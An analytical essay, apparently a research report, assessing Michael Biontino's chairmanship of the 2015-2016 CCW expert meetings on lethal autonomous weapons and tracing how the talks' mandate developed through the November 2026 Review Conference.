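Many of the compliments governments gave Biontino are weak evidence of what they thought of his chairmanship. Meier congratulated him and promised "full support" on the first morning of the 2015 meeting, before Biontino had chaired any sessions, and did much the same in 2016. Meier's thanks for the "Food for Thought" paper are slightly better evidence, since Biontino had already written it, but Meier did not say what was good about it. He was more specific in 2016, when he welcomed the ample time Biontino had set aside for reaching a common understanding of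 the weapons.

India gave a clearer reason for its praise. On the last day of the 2015 meeting, its ambassador, Venkatesh Varma, credited the week's active discussions "in no small measure" to Biontino's efforts to bring states, experts and non-governmental groups together (Varma, 2015, *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). But Varma also said it was unclear whether the meeting had brought states closer to a common understanding, though Biontino had told UN Geneva that he wanted to concentrate on issues that could lead to common understandings and that the meeting had achieved its task.

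India also proposed that the next meeting give delegations more time to work things out among themselves. Wareham quotes it as saying that the key question might now be "not input from outside, but common ground inside", and that delegations might no longer need outside experts.

Biontino only partly followed this advice. He invited more outside speakers in 2016, not fewer, but delegations also had more than four hours to bargain over a text during the consultations on the recommendations. India wanted agreement inside the CCW for its own reasons. *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (Varma, 2015) argues that the treaty brings together the main users and producers of such weapons, so what they agree there is more likely to have a practical effect.

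In April 2015 China asked that chairs, coordinators and experts rotate by region, and noted that few developing countries were attending. It also worried that countries unable to build autonomous weapons would become their victims, and that assuming existing law applied might make the weapons look legitimate.

The complaint was largely justified. Both chairs so far had come from western Europe, though most of the friends of the chair had not. In Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers for 2015, only Monika Chansoria, from a research centre in Delhi, appears with an institution outside Europe and North America. Heyns, a South African, is listed under his UN post. The 2016 speakers came from a wider range of countries, including Brazil, Colombia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and Sri Lanka. The chair did not rotate to another region until the GGE.

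Boulanin was not a delegate, though two of his SIPRI colleagues spoke at the 2015 meeting and he spoke at the next one. He found that the rival positions of 2014 had hardened in 2015, sometimes at the risk of widening the gap between them. Biontino had invited experts to help reconcile views on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Boulanin wrote that delegates then argued less about that and more about whether to approach the subject through technology or through politics and ethics. This suggests that Biontino could change what delegates argued about more easily than he could bring their positions closer.

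Governments could also comment on his draft reports. India, Cuba and the United States were among those that did so in 2015, and China, India, the Netherlands and Britain did so in 2016. Wareham does not say what changes any of them wanted, and the statements Reaching Critical Will collected in 2015 include none from a government on the draft.

UN Geneva's log of the 2016 session, *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), lists only speakers and times. The four governments spoke for just over three minutes in total, with India speaking longest, at 65 seconds. Comments that short were probably requests for small corrections, but this can't be confirmed from the log.

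## Where the judgements conflict, and what later events show

### Weapons reviews: a first step or a diversion

Germany and the United States wanted states to start by being more open about new weapons, especially about how they review whether those weapons are legal. Biontino called interest in this "widespread". Pakistan and Human Rights Watch objected, as did Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines. The ICRC said national reviews could not replace international action.

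Angela Kane, the UN's former disarmament chief, writes in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that Biontino used his 2015 report to urge states to examine weapons reviews in depth. He gave them the chance on the Wednesday of the 2016 meeting. The programme, according to Wareham, called for states to present their own procedures, but the four scheduled speakers came from the ICRC and universities. Governments described their procedures in the discussion afterwards, where 22 of them spoke, more than in any other thematic discussion that week. Germany circulated a paper about its defence ministry's permanent steering group for reviews, Belgium shared a presentation by its review commission, and Japan said its lawyers reviewed a weapon at each phase of acquiring it.

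Biontino was right that interest in the reviews was widespread, but several of the 22 had doubts about them. India pointed out that not all states carry out reviews, and asked those that do how many times they had rejected a weapon. Wareham records no answer. China saw some value in reviews but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with "deficiencies", and Brazil agreed. New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to tell if a weapon had broken the law. The doubts were not limited to supporters of a ban, since none of these four was then on the Campaign's list of states calling for one.

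Supporters of the reviews also disagreed about their purpose. The United States described shared best practices as "an interim step", which left room for further measures. Britain told the same session that a preemptive ban was unnecessary as long as states made sure that weapons "can be used lawfully before being sanctioned for use". Britain was treating the reviews as a substitute for a treaty, which gave opponents good reason to call them a diversion.

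Later events give the critics some further support. In November 2017 Germany and France proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct, arguing that it was premature to prohibit weapons that did not yet exist. Several non-aligned countries criticised the proposal. Kane reports that critics found the argument hollow, given the precedent of blinding lasers.

Even so, the 2016 discussion of weapons reviews seems to have been worthwhile. It took one morning, gave states without a review procedure some examples to copy, and did not prevent a recommendation for a Group of Governmental Experts two days later. It did little to restrain the weapons themselves, because reviewing its own weapons gives a state no say over those of other states.

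### The April 2016 agreement: achievement or dilution

Biontino told delegates that every element of his first draft came from the 2015 meeting or from Monday's debate. Governments then bargained over it on Wednesday evening and during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday. On Friday the meeting broke off again until five o'clock while delegations discussed the text privately. At about ten to six he gavelled through the fourth draft.

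The three rounds of consultations were off the record, so it is hard to tell which government changed which phrase. But the closing remarks show that some governments supported the text grudgingly. China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India was "willing to live with" a reference to weapons reviews once the others had agreed to add "in the context of LAWS". Cuba backed India and accepted the draft as a compromise. Russia called the recommendations "informal" and said they would "not prejudge the results" of the Review Conference.

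Cuba wanted a ban and Russia thought even formal talks premature, so any text that both could accept was bound to be vague. The agreed text said that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE. The conference already had that power, and the phrase committed nobody. Its value was political, because a government that had not blocked it in April would have found it awkward to oppose a GGE in December.

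The GGE's task was to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". It could do this by listing several courses of action and recommending one, or by finding that it could recommend none. This wording did not require it to draft a treaty.

The wording on human control was the hardest compromise to judge. The text affirmed the "critical importance" of "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control, which campaigners wanted, and the American preference for appropriate human judgment. The text kept the American adjective "appropriate" but used "involvement" instead of "control" or "judgment". "Involvement" is weaker than either, since a person who only switches a weapon on is involved in what it does. The text also called states' views on human involvement critically important, which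 is a weaker claim than calling the involvement itself essential. Biontino's own report was firmer on life-and-death decisions.

The recommendations did contain some things campaigners could use. Under them, the GGE would work on a definition and consider ethics, the risk of an arms race, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and whether they would make wars easier to start. The recommendations listed the subject among the CCW's "priorities", but work there should continue "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". That clause protected states such as Mexico that were willing to negotiate elsewhere.

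Biontino told the closing session that the agreement "shows we are moving forward and can now concentrate on substance", but the campaigners called it unambitious. Two years later, Kane described the GGE's mandate as "rather robust". She judged it as a UN official who had seen many such mandates, while the campaigners compared it with the treaty they wanted. The content was clearly diluted, but the likely alternative that Friday was no recommendation at all, which would have left the Review Conference to start the argument over a GGE from the beginning.

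### What states decided in December 2016

The recommendations left open how long the GGE would meet. According to a footnote, states would consult before the Review Conference on the "appropriate period of time". At the April meeting there had been wide support for about six weeks spread over 2017 and 2018.

As Kane points out, the ten days that the Review Conference granted for 2017 doubled the previous one week a year. That was still a third less than the three weeks a year implied by the six-week proposal. States lost half of the ten days when they cancelled a session, and they scheduled two more weeks for 2018. The GGE therefore got about three weeks over the two years, half of what many governments had supported in April 2016.

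The rest of the April text fared better. According to Kane, states approved the recommended mandate "with only minor revisions". Russia had called the text informal, but in the GGE's November 2023 mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) document, states still told the group to adhere to the "agreed recommendations" submitted to the Fifth Review Conference, evidently those of April 2016.

### The chair and the consensus rule

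Kane's lesson from this for later chairs was that "the stronger the recommendation, the stronger the next mandate". If she is right, the states largely settled the GGE's mandate in April 2016, working from Biontino's drafts, eight months before the formal decision. That would mean he had more influence than his formal powers suggest.

Kane also compared Biontino with his successor, India's Amandeep Singh Gill, who took the chair after the non-aligned states argued that two western Europeans in a row were enough. In her account, Gill took "a very conservative approach", holding that states could not examine solutions until they had "the diagnosis right", and his preparatory paper was "essentially unambitious". By May 2018 she had found in her consultations that some participants thought him too cautious, and some felt that his summary did not fully reflect what they had said. She suggested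 that he appoint friends of the chair, as Biontino had, so that governments with other views could influence the proceedings more directly. She wrote that the choice of the next chair would be crucial, "as the difference in approach and activism between Germany and India has ...".

This is probably the clearest praise of Biontino's chairmanship from someone with no need to be polite to him at the time. But Kane, like Biontino, is German, and she does not say whom she consulted about Gill. Gill's task was also always likely to provoke more resistance, because he had to get states to start deciding what the talks were for, while Biontino had to get them to agree to further talks.

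Kane did not think a more active chair could overcome the consensus rule, either. She considered a mandate to negotiate "very unlikely" in 2018, because a few states opposed it and the rule let them block it. She expected those states to resist any move to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority. The General Assembly later passed a resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

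Later chairs had mixed results under the same rule. The GGE of 2020–2021 was supposed to send a report to the Sixth Review Conference, but Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records that it could not agree on one. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands led the GGE from 2024 to 2026, and according to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including a set of elements for an instrument.

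Sometimes the consensus rule stopped the work before a chair could do much about it. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if other states restricted observers, so states met informally instead.

The evidence therefore suggests that the consensus rule was the main cause of the slow pace. A chair could affect what states discussed and how close they came to the fullest agreement possible. Biontino seems to have done fairly well at this in April 2016, given that China and Russia accepted his fourth draft with little enthusiasm. They might have accepted a slightly stronger one, though, because diplomats often complain about texts they are content to accept.

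### What the formal talks produced

The GGE began late because several states had not paid their share of the costs. Kane names Brazil, which had apparently paid nothing since 2010, as the main culprit. The states cancelled the first of the two sessions planned for 2017, so the group did not meet until November, about nineteen months after Biontino's last meeting. Campaigners called 2017 "a lost year".

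Wareham argued in 2015 that a GGE would widen participation, but attendance fell from 94 states in April 2016 to 84 at the GGE's first session in November 2017 and 82 at its second in April 2018. Kane found that by the 2018 session there were also fewer scientists and outside experts, and that they had less standing than before.

At the first session, states agreed that humanitarian law continues to apply and that they remain responsible for any weapon they deploy, but most were unhappy with the lack of urgency. By April 2018 the number of states calling for a ban had risen to 26, including China, though China wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons. In August 2019 the group negotiated until 3:08 a.m. to adopt another report. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, found the report's content disappointing and its plan for further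 work "unambitious", the same complaint as in 2016.

States slowly widened the task. At the end of 2021 they asked the GGE to work on possible measures (United Nations, 2022), and two years later they mentioned an instrument. The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, went further. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the conference's wording.

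| When states agreed it | Task they set for the talks |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options" |
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2026 decision gave states two years to produce the instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaigners' coalition counted wide support for a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to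 an AFP report carried by Geo News (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

Løvold describes how the text became weaker overnight. On Friday states were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

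Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of this account comes from a closed meeting. But news agencies confirm the main points. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

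Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might view it positively or negatively. Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". A diplomat who attended told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

The formal talks have so far failed to meet Human Rights Watch's 2015 plan, which called for a treaty text to be ready by the end of 2018. Ten years after Biontino's last meeting, states had set a date of 2028 for an instrument that might not bind any state. The talks did move from discussing options to working on a text, which the informal meetings could not have done, but the change took a decade. Activists said that by then armed drones able to strike targets on their own had already been used to some extent in war.

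A bolder draft in April 2016 probably would not have led to treaty negotiations. Russia called formal talks premature that week and still rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026, after several changes of chair. It is less clear whether Biontino could have won smaller gains, such as a fixed number of weeks for the GGE or firmer language on human control, because the bargaining was off the record and governments' positions may have hardened later. The GGE's failure to produce a treaty also does not show that states would have done better outside the CCW. They might have agreed on a treaty sooner elsewhere, but Russia and the United States could have refused to join it.
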